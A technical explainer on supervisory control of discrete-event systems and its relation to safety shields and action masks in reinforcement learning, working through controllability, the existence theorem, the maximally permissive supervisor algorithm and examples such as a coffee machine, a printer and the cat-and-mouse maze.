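# Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems and Shields for Reinforcement Learning

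## What are supervisors, shields and action masks?

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering that deals with systems driven by discrete events, such as a packet arriving, a machine breaking down or a customer leaving a queue. Given a model of such a system and a rule it must obey, the theory provides a way to compute a *supervisor*, a controller that enforces the rule only by forbidding events. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham founded the theory in the 1980s. Some thirty years later, computer scientists began to build *shields* to keep learning programs from doing damage while they learn. A shield uses a model and a rule to block unsafe actions. Meanwhile, programmers of game-playing agents had adopted a simpler device, the *action mask*, a list of the moves the agent may not pick right now.

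Supervisors, shields and action masks look much alike, which raises the questions of whether a shield is a supervisor under another name and whether the people who built shields knew it. If a shield is a supervisor, decades of theorems about what supervisors can and cannot enforce may already settle questions that shield builders still treat as open.

The phrase "supervisory control" also has an unrelated meaning. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, used it for the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, as operators do in power plants and modern aircraft. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor is a mathematical function that can run without a human operator.

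### Events, strings and automata

A discrete-event system changes state only when one of a finite set of named events occurs. The simplest models track the order of events but not their timing. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, illustrates the idea with a factory machine that is idle, working or down. *Start* takes the machine from idle to working, *finish* returns it from working to idle, *break* takes it from working to down, and *repair* brings it from down back to idle.

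A *string* is a finite sequence of events, such as *start finish start break*. The empty string, written ε, describes a machine in which no event has occurred yet. A string u is a *prefix* of a string v if v begins with u. A *language* is any set of strings, and the machine's behaviour is the language L of all strings it can produce. L contains every prefix of each of its members, because the machine must produce *start* before it can produce *start finish*.

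Writing out L as a list is hopeless, since it is infinite. A *finite automaton* describes it compactly: a finite set of states, an initial state, and a transition function that gives the next state for a state and an event. The function has gaps, since *finish* leads nowhere from idle. (Ramadge and Wonham call the automaton a "generator", because they picture it producing events spontaneously as it moves along its own arrows.) For the machine, the result is

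L = (*start finish* + *start break repair*)\* (ε + *start* + *start break*),

where + means "or" and the star means "any number of times, including none". The machine runs through any number of full cycles and may then be partway through another.

The designer can also choose some states as *marked states*, which represent a completed task. Here only idle is marked, so the marked language L<sub>m</sub> is just the first bracket of the formula, with its star. A system is *nonblocking* if every string in L is a prefix of some string in L<sub>m</sub>, which means that a marked state can still be reached whatever has happened so far. The machine is nonblocking, but it would not be if nobody could repair it, because no continuation of *start break* would lead back to idle.

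### Plant, specification and supervisor

Control engineers call the system they want to control the *plant*, and their model of it includes everything it could do if nothing were forbidden. The *specification* is the set of event sequences or states that the designer allows. Ramadge and Wonham make one assumption about the means of control, which is that a supervisor can forbid some events, called *controllable*, but not others, called *uncontrollable*, such as a breakdown or the loss of a packet in a communication channel.

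Formally, a supervisor is a map f that assigns to each string w in L a set f(w) of permitted events. This set must always include all the uncontrollable events. After w, the next event has to lie in f(w) and also be possible in the plant's current state. Nothing in the definition lets the supervisor pick one of the permitted events or make it happen. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that this is why the theory has its own word: engineers conventionally think of a "controller" as something that forces, and a supervisor only disables. (They add that the theory can model forcing when a designer needs it.)

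Suppose the designer of the factory machine can withhold *start* and *repair* but cannot prevent *finish* or *break*, and the budget covers only one repair. The specification is then "at most one *repair*". An obvious supervisor forbids only the second repair. This obeys the specification, but a second breakdown leaves the machine permanently broken, so the controlled system blocks. A better supervisor forbids *start* after the first repair, since another job might end in a breakdown that nobody is allowed to repair. This supervisor needs a memory, because the machine is idle both before its first job and after its repair, but *start* is acceptable only in the first case. That is why f takes the whole string of past events as its input, not just the present state.

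A supervisor that always forbids *start* would also satisfy the specification, but it would be useless. Ramadge and Wonham therefore asked for the *maximally permissive* supervisor, which allows everything that any other correct supervisor would allow. Whether one exists depends on the specification, and first on whether uncontrollable events can violate it.

The theory was slow to find readers. By 1980, as Wonham and colleagues recount, control theory had settled concepts for systems described by differential equations. People who worked on factories, traffic and databases relied mostly on simulation, queueing models and hand-checked programs. They had no general way to compute a controller from a statement of what it should achieve, and often did not clearly separate the controller from the thing controlled. *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1982), a two-page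 conference paper, opened the new line of work. Computer scientists found its finite automata trivial. Control engineers thought them irrelevant, and an anonymous reviewer wrote that "finite automata have no place in control engineering." The full account, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987), appeared only after two other journals had been tried. It reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable language inside the one that the designer permits.

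### Learning by trial and error

Shields come from a different field, *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called the *agent* learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The usual model of the environment is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the agent the standard aim of finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>,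 where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks. In one cell next to a building, the action "north" moves the drone north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it into the wall. The agent starts without these probabilities, so it has to *explore*, which means trying actions to learn what they do.

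A large negative reward for hitting a wall is not enough to keep an agent safe, mainly because the penalty arrives after the crash. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) illustrates this problem with a puzzle from earlier work, in which an agent has two actions, one with unboundedly good reward and the other with unboundedly bad reward, and can only guess which is which. The paper points out that most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for instance because rewards are bounded or because the environment resets after each episode. This assumption is reasonable for a video game but not for a surgical robot.

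A larger penalty still comes only after the violation. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties early in training can also trap an agent in an overly cautious policy that never tries risky but rewarding regions. Penalties do not guarantee safety after training either, and neither do more refined methods that train an agent under a separate safety constraint. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) note in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that these methods often perform well in experiments but lack a formal guarantee, so a catastrophic failure in use remains possible. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while a second drone tried to ram it, with a negative reward for each safety violation. The agent eventually learned to avoid collisions but committed many violations while learning, whereas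 with a shield it committed none.

### Safety and liveness

"Safe" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in everyday use. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as the set of infinite executions that satisfy it. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every execution that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property, because a collision happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, because no finite flight log can rule out that the drone will arrive later.

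Adding a deadline turns a requirement that something eventually happen into a safety property. "The drone arrives within thirty minutes" is a safety property because, once thirty minutes pass without an arrival, nothing that happens later can satisfy it. Safety properties can also depend on earlier events, like the rule about repairs above. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds.

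Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety part is the smallest safety property that contains P. The liveness part consists of all executions that are in P or outside the safety part. The intersection of these two sets is exactly P, and the main step of the proof is to show that the second set is a liveness property.

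The distinction matters because a device that only forbids things can prevent a bad event but does not by itself make a good one occur. Nonblocking is weaker than liveness because it requires only that the task can always still be completed. A nonblocking system may loop forever without completing anything.

### The devices side by side

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields to protect hardware designs too complex to verify, before shields were used in learning. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate logic for sensors, weather and time of day, but it must always follow a few rules: the lights for the two roads are never both green, both are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both turn red before green passes from one road to the other. The shield sits behind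 the controller, reads its inputs and outputs, and corrects an output only when necessary and as little as possible.

In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues, including two of the inventors of the hardware shield, applied the same idea to a learning agent. They computed the shield in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment, by solving a game with the environment as the opponent. A *pre-shield* (which they call "preemptive"), placed before the agent, gives it a list of safe actions, while a *post-shield* ("post-posed"), placed after the agent, replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

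Action masks were developed for a more mundane problem, which is keeping an agent from choosing illegal actions. In one encoding of the video game Dota 2, most of the 1,837,080 possible actions are illegal at any given moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to set the probability of each illegal action to practically zero before the agent samples its move.

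| Device | What it observes | What it outputs | Where the final choice lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The string of past events | The set of events permitted next, which includes every uncontrollable one | With the plant, which generates one of the permitted events |
| Pre-shield | The safety-relevant features of the current state, and the actions the agent has taken | The set of safe actions | With the agent |
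| Post-shield | The same features, and the action the agent proposes | A single action | With the agent if its proposal is safe, otherwise with the shield |
| Action mask | Nothing on its own; other software fills it in from the current state | Zero probability for the listed actions | With the agent, which draws from the remaining actions |

An action mask only passes a list of forbidden actions to the learning algorithm, and that list can come from a shield or from the rules of a game. Könighofer and colleagues recommend using masks for pre-shields because several common learning algorithms already have versions that accept such a list. A pre-shield, like a supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense, only removes options, whereas a post-shield selects an action itself when it overrides the agent. What a pre-shield or supervisor can achieve depends on which events it cannot forbid, such as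 breakdowns in a factory or gusts of wind over a city.

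## Which rules can be enforced by only forbidding events?

A supervisor can prevent a factory machine from starting a job, but not from breaking down while it works. There are therefore rules that no supervisor can enforce. Ramadge and Wonham found an exact test for whether a rule can be enforced. The test uses only the rule, the plant's behaviour and the list of uncontrollable events. When a rule passes, the proof also yields a supervisor that enforces it.

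### The supervised plant

Let Σ be the set of all events, Σ<sub>c</sub> the controllable ones and Σ<sub>u</sub> the uncontrollable ones. After every string w in the plant's language L, the supervisor's set of permitted events f(w) must satisfy

Σ<sub>u</sub> ⊆ f(w) ⊆ Σ.

The left half of this formula fully defines the limit on the supervisor's power. After each string, the factory machine's supervisor can permit *start*, *repair*, both or neither.

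Two rules generate L<sub>f</sub>, the behaviour of the supervised plant, one event at a time:

1. The empty string ε is in L<sub>f</sub>.
2. If w is in L<sub>f</sub>, then wσ (the string w followed by the event σ) is in L<sub>f</sub> exactly when σ is in f(w) and wσ is in L.

Nothing else is in L<sub>f</sub>. For example, suppose the supervisor f allows one repair and then forbids *start*. An idle machine can only *start*, and f permits this at first, so *start* is in L<sub>f</sub>. Next the machine can *finish* or *break*, and f cannot control which. If it breaks, *repair* is possible and permitted. The machine is then idle again, but f now forbids *start*, so *start break repair* has no continuation in L<sub>f</sub>.

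*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) points out that even when f leaves only one event enabled, that event may never occur if the plant is allowed to stay in its current state.

The map f is defined on infinitely many strings, so an engineer needs a finite way to write it down. Ramadge and Wonham use an automaton that follows the plant's events, with a set of permitted events attached to each of its states. For the machine, an automaton with two states is enough, one for "no repair yet" and one for "already repaired".

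### The controllability condition

Let K be the specification, written as a set of strings that the plant can produce and the designer allows. Write K̄ for the set of all prefixes of strings in K. Then K is *controllable* with respect to L if

K̄Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

K̄Σ<sub>u</sub> is the set of all strings made of a prefix of K followed by one uncontrollable event, and intersecting it with L keeps only the strings that the plant can produce. The formula means that if the rule allows everything that has happened so far, and an uncontrollable event can happen next, then the rule must allow that event too.

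Wonham and colleagues acknowledge that the idea draws on the geometric theory of regulation for linear systems. In that theory, engineers design feedback by looking for suitable subspaces of the system's state space, including those that feedback can keep the state from leaving. Supervisory control uses a language in place of the subspace.

Reniers and Cai (2024) point out in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* that every specification is controllable if there are no uncontrollable events, and that L itself is always controllable, since enforcing it means forbidding nothing. If every event is uncontrollable, L is the only nonempty prefix-closed specification that is controllable. The empty language is also controllable, but only because it has no strings to check. No supervisor can achieve it, because L<sub>f</sub> always contains at least ε.

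### The existence theorem

Ramadge and Wonham's theorem states that, for K contained in L, a supervisor f with L<sub>f</sub> = K exists if and only if K is nonempty, prefix closed and controllable. K is *prefix closed* if it contains every prefix of each of its strings, so K̄ = K. A second version covers specifications that list only completed tasks and require the system to stay nonblocking. Both versions assume the supervisor sees every event.

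Suppose first that some supervisor achieves K, so that L<sub>f</sub> = K. Then K contains ε, so it is not empty. It is prefix closed because the two rules above add a nonempty string only after adding the same string minus its last event. To check controllability, take any w in K and any uncontrollable event σ that the plant can produce after w. Every supervisor permits σ, so wσ is in L<sub>f</sub> = K.

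Now suppose instead that K is nonempty, prefix closed and controllable. After each w in K, let the supervisor permit all the uncontrollable events, plus those controllable events that keep the string in K:

f(w) = Σ<sub>u</sub> ∪ {σ ∈ Σ<sub>c</sub> : wσ ∈ K}.

After a string outside K, f may permit anything, since the supervised plant never generates such a string. Both K and L<sub>f</sub> contain ε. Suppose they contain the same strings up to some length, and let w be a string of that length in both. The supervisor permits a controllable event after w precisely when the result is in K. It also permits every uncontrollable event, but if the plant can produce one after w, the result is in K because K is controllable. This is the only step that uses controllability. So K and L<sub>f</sub> also agree on strings one event longer, and by induction they are equal.

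The requirement that the supervised plant's behavior be exactly K matters, because Ehlers and colleagues show that the problem becomes trivial if the plant only has to stay inside K. The supervisor can then forbid every controllable event at all times. No supervisor allows less than this one, so if the plant still leaves K, no supervisor can prevent it. If the plant stays inside K, the problem is solved, though the supervised plant usually does nothing useful.

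### A coffee machine

Ehlers and colleagues illustrate the theory with a coffee machine that has four events: a customer presses the button (*c*), the machine grinds (*g*), it brews (*b*), and it releases the coffee into the cup (*r*). Before the first press, only *c* is possible. After that press, the machine can grind and brew any number of times in any order until *r* returns it to idle. The customer can still press the button during this time, but the machine ignores it.

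Without a supervisor, this machine can brew before it has ground anything. The designer wants each cup to follow one of two recipes, either one grind and two brews or two grinds and three brews, with all grinding before brewing. The supervisor can switch the grinder, the brewer and the spout on and off, so *g*, *b* and *r* are controllable, but *c* is not.

| String so far | Permitted next, besides *c* | Reason |
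|---|---|---|
| *c* | *g* | Grinding comes first |
| *c g* | *g*, *b* | Both recipes are still possible |
| *c g b* | *b* | The weaker recipe needs a second brew |
| *c g g* | *b* | No recipe has a third grind |
| *c g b b* | *r* | The weaker recipe is complete |
| *c g g b* and *c g g b b* | *b* | The stronger recipe needs three brews |
| *c g g b b b* | *r* | The stronger recipe is complete |

After *c g* the supervisor leaves the recipe open, and whichever event the machine produces next settles it.

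Only *c* needs to be checked for controllability. The plant can produce *c* at any time, so the specification must always allow it. It does, because Ehlers and colleagues wrote it so that extra presses during preparation are legal and change nothing. If they had listed only sequences without extra presses, such as *c g b b r*, the specification would have failed the test. The string *c c* begins with an allowed press and continues with an uncontrollable event, but it is not a prefix of any of those sequences.

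The test also fails if any of the other three events is uncontrollable. If the supervisor cannot stop the grinder, the machine may grind three times or more. If it cannot stop the brewer, *c b* is possible, and if it cannot stop the spout, *c r* delivers an empty cup. Ehlers and colleagues conclude that no supervisor can enforce the required behavior in any of these cases.

### A printer that must never break down

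*Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) models an office printer that is idle, working, broken or sold. A working printer can finish its job, have the job cancelled, or break down. The owner can fix or sell a broken printer. Starting, cancelling, fixing and selling are controllable events, while finishing and breaking down are not.

The rule "nobody ever cancels a job" passes the test because it removes only a controllable event, so the supervisor can forbid cancelling while the printer works. The rule "the printer works as usual but never breaks down" fails. It allows *start* but not *start breakdown*, and the supervisor cannot prevent the printer from breaking down after it starts.

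A supervisor could still prevent breakdowns by forbidding *start*, but no supervisor can permit printing and also rule out breakdowns. A rule fails the test when it permits a situation in which an uncontrollable event would immediately break it. To enforce such a rule as written, the supervisor would have to forbid that event, which it cannot do.

A computer can look for such situations by running the plant's automaton and the specification's automaton in parallel. At every pair of states they can reach together, it checks that each uncontrollable event possible in the plant is also possible in the specification. Ramadge and Wonham state that this takes on the order of mn computation for a plant with m states and a specification with n states.

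This check is reliable when both automata are deterministic, meaning that an event never leads from one state to two different states. Otherwise, comparing strings can miss a problem. *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata* (Keiren and Reniers, 2025) compares ten definitions from the literature. In one of its examples, a controllable event can take the supervisor's automaton to either of two states, only one of which permits the uncontrollable event that the plant can produce next. The supervisor's language passes the check because one state permits the event, but in the other state the supervisor would have to block an event it cannot block. Two stricter definitions, which Keiren and Reniers prove equivalent, detect the problem by checking every state the supervisor might be in.

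### Repairing a rule that fails

The usual fix for a rule that cannot be enforced is to tighten it. In Cai's second example, a warehouse robot fetches goods from shelves and must never enter the area where people work. Only traffic lights can stop it, and only some stretches of its route have them, so a move is controllable only if there is a light on that stretch. The robot can reach the human area from two groups of shelves, but only the route from the first group has a light. The rule "go anywhere except the human area" therefore cannot be enforced, because it allows the robot to visit the second group, and from there nothing can stop it from entering the human area. There is a light on the way into the second group, so the tighter rule "stay out of the human area and away from the second group of shelves" can be enforced, and the robot can still collect goods from the first group. Every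 specification has a largest controllable part, which forbids no more than necessary.

Sometimes it makes more sense to loosen the rule. For example, the coffee specification can allow extra button presses, which do no harm because the machine ignores them. Ramadge and Wonham note that the intersection of prefix-closed controllable languages is again controllable, so there is also a smallest prefix-closed controllable specification that contains a given one. For the printer, this specification adds the breakdown but no events after it. Fixing and selling are controllable, so the supervisor can forbid both and leave the printer broken, which the owner may or may not accept.

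The remaining option is to change the equipment. A light between the second group of shelves and the human area would make the robot's original rule enforceable. Cai attributes uncontrollability to a lack of technology, and if the robot obeys commands for every move, all its moves are controllable.

Better equipment can also let a supervisor *force* certain events, which then happen before anything else can. Reniers and Cai study such supervisors. Air traffic control, for example, can force a plane to land within fifteen minutes, although it cannot forbid landing, since every plane has to come down eventually. Forcing gives the supervisor a second way to enforce a rule when a dangerous uncontrollable event is possible, because it can force another event first. At that point the rule must allow at least one forcible event and no event that is not forcible, since forcing shuts out all the others.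 Reniers and Cai prove that, again, a suitable supervisor exists exactly when the rule meets this weaker condition.

Forcing an event can also prevent useful behavior. If the printer's owner could force a cancellation that always came before a breakdown, it would also come before the end of the job. If cancelling were the only forcible event, the printer would start and stop without ever completing a document.

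### The same rule in a different plant

Whether a rule is controllable depends on both L and Σ<sub>u</sub>, since both appear in the condition. In the traffic light and coffee grinder examples, the same rule on the same machine passes or fails depending on what the supervisor can switch off. Changing L can also change the result. If the manufacturer fits the coffee machine with a button that locks during preparation, the plant can no longer produce *c c*. The specification that lists only tidy sequences then passes, even though the button press is still uncontrollable.

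Ehlers and colleagues use the same repair on another version of the coffee rule, which requires the machine, after any press, to grind for two time steps and then brew for three without grinding. If the customer presses the button in steps one and two, the second press requires grinding in step three but the first forbids it. One of their two solutions is to assume that nobody can press the button while the machine is running. This is a claim about the plant, so it has to be true of the real machine.

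One rule for Cai's printer requires the owner to fix it after the first breakdown and sell it after the second. The rule is controllable even though it doesn't allow a third breakdown and breakdowns are uncontrollable. After the second breakdown, the rule allows only a sale, and in Cai's model a sold printer does nothing more, so the plant never produces a third breakdown under this rule. If the model let a sold printer break down again, the rule would not be controllable.

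A designer who is unsure whether an event can happen should include it in the model. If a prefix-closed rule passes the test for one plant, it also passes for any plant with less possible behaviour, once the strings that the smaller plant cannot produce are dropped from the rule. Leaving out something that can happen is dangerous because a rule that no supervisor can enforce may then pass.

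## How is the least restrictive supervisor computed?

A rule that fails the controllability test can be tightened until it passes, and one of the tightened versions always allows everything the others allow. The maximally permissive supervisor enforces this version. For finite automata, a procedure that mostly deletes states can find it.

### Why there is a largest controllable part

If K₁ and K₂ are controllable subsets of a specification K, their union is also controllable. Let w be a prefix of a string in K₁ ∪ K₂, and let σ be an uncontrollable event that the plant can produce after w. Then w is a prefix of a string in K₁ or K₂. Because that subset is controllable, wσ is also a prefix of one of its strings, and therefore of a string in K₁ ∪ K₂, as controllability requires.

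The argument works for any number of languages, even infinitely many, so the union of all the controllable languages inside K is also controllable. This union is the largest controllable language inside K, since it contains all the others. Ramadge and Wonham call it the *supremal controllable sublanguage* of K and write it K↑. It is unique because two such languages would contain each other and so be equal.

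Taking unions also preserves nonblocking. If two supervisors each keep a marked state reachable, so does their union, because every string it allows is allowed by at least one of them, and the union also allows that supervisor's continuation to a marked state.

Ehlers and colleagues prove the same result by combining supervisors directly, so that after each string the combination permits whatever either supervisor permits. The combination may allow a string that one supervisor would have prevented, so what that supervisor permits after the string matters, although it wouldn't if the supervisor worked alone. The combination is correct if each supervisor forbids all controllable events after any string that it would have prevented.

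K↑ can be empty. Ehlers and colleagues give a plant that can only produce *u*, then *c*, then *u* again, where *u* is uncontrollable and *c* is controllable. Both *u c* and *u c u* complete a task, but the designer accepts only *u c*. No supervisor can prevent the first *u*. If the supervisor then permits *c*, the second *u* may follow and break the rule. If it forbids *c*, the plant is stuck with its task unfinished. The only controllable part of this rule is the empty language, so no supervisor can satisfy the rule.

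This problem has a single best solution, but Ramadge and Wonham note that some extensions of the model do not, for instance those with communication delays or simultaneous events. When a best solution exists, it makes finding any solution easier. Suppose a designer requires that the supervised plant can do at least everything in a language A and nothing outside a language B. The designer only needs to compute B↑ and check whether it contains A. If it does not, no supervisor meets both requirements.

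### Deleting states until nothing changes

Ramadge and Wonham describe K↑ as the largest fixed point of an operator Ω on languages, which means the largest language J with Ω(J) = J. The operator is

Ω(J) = K ∩ sup{T : T = T̄, TΣ<sub>u</sub> ∩ L ⊆ J̄},

where "sup" stands for the largest language T that meets the two conditions. Ω(J) keeps a string of K only if, after every prefix of that string, each uncontrollable event that the plant can produce leads to a prefix of something in J. Starting from J = K and applying Ω again and again removes strings until nothing changes.

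On automata, the same computation is a matter of deleting states:

1. Form the product of the plant and the specification. Its states are pairs of a plant state and a specification state.
2. Delete the forbidden states. These are the pairs that the designer rules out, and the pairs in which the plant can produce an uncontrollable event that the specification does not allow.
3. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
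4. Delete every state that can no longer reach a marked state.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until neither deletes anything.

The remaining states describe the supervised plant. In each one, the supervisor permits all uncontrollable events and any controllable events that lead to a remaining state. If the procedure deletes the initial state, no supervisor exists.

The repetition is necessary because each kind of deletion can cause the other. In the *u c u* plant, with states numbered 0 to 3, the rule forbids only the last event, so step 2 deletes state 3. Step 3 then deletes state 2, because the second *u* leads from there to state 3. State 2 was the only other marked state, so states 0 and 1 can no longer reach one, and step 4 deletes them both, leaving no states in the plant.

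Each step deletes only states that every correct supervisor must keep the plant out of. Suppose this is true of the states deleted so far. If an uncontrollable event leads from another state into one of them, a correct supervisor must keep the plant out of that state too, because it cannot disable the event. The same applies to a state that can reach a marked state only through deleted ones, because from there the plant would either enter a deleted state or be blocked. The supervisor that permits everything else is therefore maximally permissive.

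For a plant with m states and a specification with n states, the product has at most mn states. Each round that changes anything deletes at least one state, so there are at most mn such rounds. A round takes time roughly proportional to mn, so the worst-case running time is on the order of m²n². Ehlers and colleagues add that the running time falls to the order of mn in some cases, such as when every allowed string counts as a completed task. Blocking is then impossible, so a single backward pass along the uncontrollable events is enough.

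### Two machines and a buffer

For example, suppose a production line has two machines with a one-part buffer between them. Each machine is either idle or working. Machine 1 puts a part into the buffer when it finishes, and machine 2 takes a part out when it starts. The supervisor can prevent a machine from starting but not from finishing. Machine 1 must never deliver to a full buffer, and machine 2 must never start when the buffer is empty. The line begins with both machines idle and the buffer empty, and this is also the marked state.

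The plant has four states, one for each combination of idle and working. The specification has two, for an empty and a full buffer, so the product has eight.

| State | Machine 1 | Buffer | Machine 2 | What the rule allows next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | idle | empty | idle | *start 1*, to B |
| B | working | empty | idle | *finish 1*, to C |
| C | idle | full | idle | *start 1*, to D; *start 2*, to E |
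| D | working | full | idle | *start 2*, to F |
| E | idle | empty | working | *start 1*, to F; *finish 2*, to A |
| F | working | empty | working | *finish 1*, to G; *finish 2*, to B |
| G | idle | full | working | *start 1*, to H; *finish 2*, to C |
| H | working | full | working | *finish 2*, to D |

In D and H, machine 1 is working while the buffer is full. It can finish at any moment, which would break the rule, so step 2 deletes both states. D is deleted even though machine 2 could start and empty the buffer in time, because the supervisor cannot force machine 2 to start.

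Step 3 deletes nothing more, because the other six states lead to D and H only through the two *start 1* transitions from C and G, which the supervisor can forbid. Step 4 deletes nothing either, because all six states can still reach A. From F, for example, the line can reach A through G, C and E.

Six states remain. The supervisor forbids *start 1* in C and G, where the buffer is full, and *start 2* in A and B, where it is empty. It therefore needs to track only whether the buffer holds a part. A more restrictive supervisor might let machine 1 start only when the buffer is empty and machine 2 is idle. That would also satisfy the rule, but it would prevent the two machines from ever working at the same time, which the least restrictive supervisor allows in F.

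The answer depends on which events are controllable. If the supervisor could hold back *finish 1*, all eight states would remain, since machine 1 could keep its part until there was room. If instead *start 1* were uncontrollable, the deletions would spread backwards. C and G would be deleted because *start 1* leads from them to D and H. B and F would follow because *finish 1* leads from them to C and G, and then A and E because *start 1* leads from them to B and F, leaving no states.

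### The cat and the mouse

Ramadge and Wonham apply the procedure to a maze with five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. A cat starts in room 2 and a mouse in room 4. Each door admits only the cat or only the mouse, and almost all the doors are one-way. The supervisor can open and close every door except one, a cat door between rooms 1 and 3 that stays open in both directions. The two animals must never be in the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to where they started. Within these limits, they should have as much freedom as possible.

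There are 25 joint states, one for each pair of rooms. Step 2 deletes the five in which the animals share a room. Step 3 deletes two more, in which one animal is in room 1 and the other in room 3, because the cat can walk through the open door. Step 4 deletes nine. In two of these, every move by either animal leads to a deleted state. In the other seven, the animals could keep moving forever without meeting, but they could never both get home. A second round deletes nothing. Of the nine states that remain, the animals can reach six from their starting positions.

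Ramadge and Wonham then merge states in which the supervisor can act the same way, which leaves two states, one for when both animals are at home and one for when either is out. When both are at home, either may leave. While the cat is out, the supervisor locks the mouse in room 4 and lets the cat roam the other rooms. While the mouse is out, the supervisor locks the cat in room 2 and lets the mouse use rooms 0, 3 and 4.

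Such a small supervisor can be hard to find. Ramadge and Wonham report that deciding whether a supervisor can work with a given number of states is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. They suspect that in practice a supervisor with a clear structure is often more useful than the smallest one.

### Growth with the number of components

The running time of m²n² grows quickly because m, the number of plant states, increases exponentially with the number of components. A plant made of p independent components with k states each has k<sup>p</sup> states, so ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states. Wonham and colleagues recall that early attempts to apply the theory in industry ran into this problem at once.

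Ramadge and Wonham's own example is a factory with three machines. Machines 1 and 2 both feed a buffer, and machine 3 takes parts from it. Each machine can be idle, working or down, so the plant has 27 states and 108 transitions. There are four rules:

- The buffer must not overflow.
- Machine 3 must not take a part from an empty buffer.
- Machines 1 and 2 get their repairs in the order in which they broke down.
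- Machine 3 gets its repairs before the other two.

With a small buffer, the four rules together make a specification with 32 states and 248 transitions. The maximally permissive supervisor has 96 states and 302 transitions, too many for Ramadge and Wonham to draw. The supervisor is correct, but nobody could tell by looking at it which part protects the buffer and which part schedules the repairs.

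They therefore build a separate supervisor for each rule. To prevent overflow, one supervisor tracks the number of empty places in the buffer minus the number of feeding machines at work, and forbids machines 1 and 2 to start when the difference is zero. Each working machine needs a reserved place because it may finish its part at any moment. States D and H of the two-machine line were removed for the same reason. Another supervisor counts the parts in the buffer and forbids machine 3 to start when there are none. Two more small automata handle the repairs. The supervisors run side by side, and a controllable event can happen only if all of them permit it. Together they allow exactly what the 96-state supervisor allows.

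For prefix-closed rules this always works, because

(K₁ ∩ K₂)↑ = K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑.

The designer can compute the largest controllable part of each rule separately, and the intersection of the results is the largest controllable part of the combined rule. This saves work because checking two n-state rules together takes on the order of n²m steps, instead of nm for checking them separately. Rules about completing tasks are harder to handle, since separate supervisors for such rules can block each other.

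Splitting up the rules does not shrink the plant, but some problems have enough structure that the supervisor can be computed without analysing the whole plant at once. For example, suppose that a plant consists of p independent components with n states each, and that at most k components may be in a critical state at the same time. The plant has n<sup>p</sup> states, but Ramadge and Wonham describe a method that finds the least restrictive supervisor in time polynomial in n and p by analysing the components one by one. They also report that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem if the components share even one event.

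A different approach is to plan at a higher level, using a simplified model of the plant that contains only significant events. Wonham and colleagues explain that if this model leaves out too much, the controlled plant is more restricted than the high-level plan specified. Adding the missing detail fixes that, but it can make the high-level model even larger than the original.

### What current tools can handle

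Modern tools describe a set of states by a condition on variables, such as "machine 1 is working and the buffer is full", instead of listing the states. They store the condition as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once, so a small diagram can represent an enormous set. The diagram's size depends on the order of the questions. For example, the diagram for "(a and b) or (c and d)" has four questions with the order a, b, c, d, but six with the order a, c, b, d.

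*Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open-source toolkit computes the least restrictive supervisor. The toolkit builds on research at Eindhoven University of Technology and was developed further through work with the Dutch infrastructure ministry, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Philips. Its algorithm is essentially the one above, applied to whole sets of states. It starts with all the states that are not forbidden and keeps those that can reach a marked state. It then works backwards along uncontrollable events to remove the states from which such events could lead out of this set, and repeats until the set stops changing. The result is a condition for each controllable event. For the two-machine line, the condition on *start 1* would be that the buffer is empty.

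The toolkit comes with 23 test models, and Hendriks and colleagues give the number of states in each before and after supervision. The largest, a movable bridge in the Netherlands, has about 6 × 10³³ states before supervision and 10²⁹ after. Another model extends the maze to a tower of three floors with five rooms each. In one version, cats and mice can enter and leave the tower, and each of the 15 rooms holds at most one cat and one mouse. This version has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion, of which about 300,000 remain after supervision.

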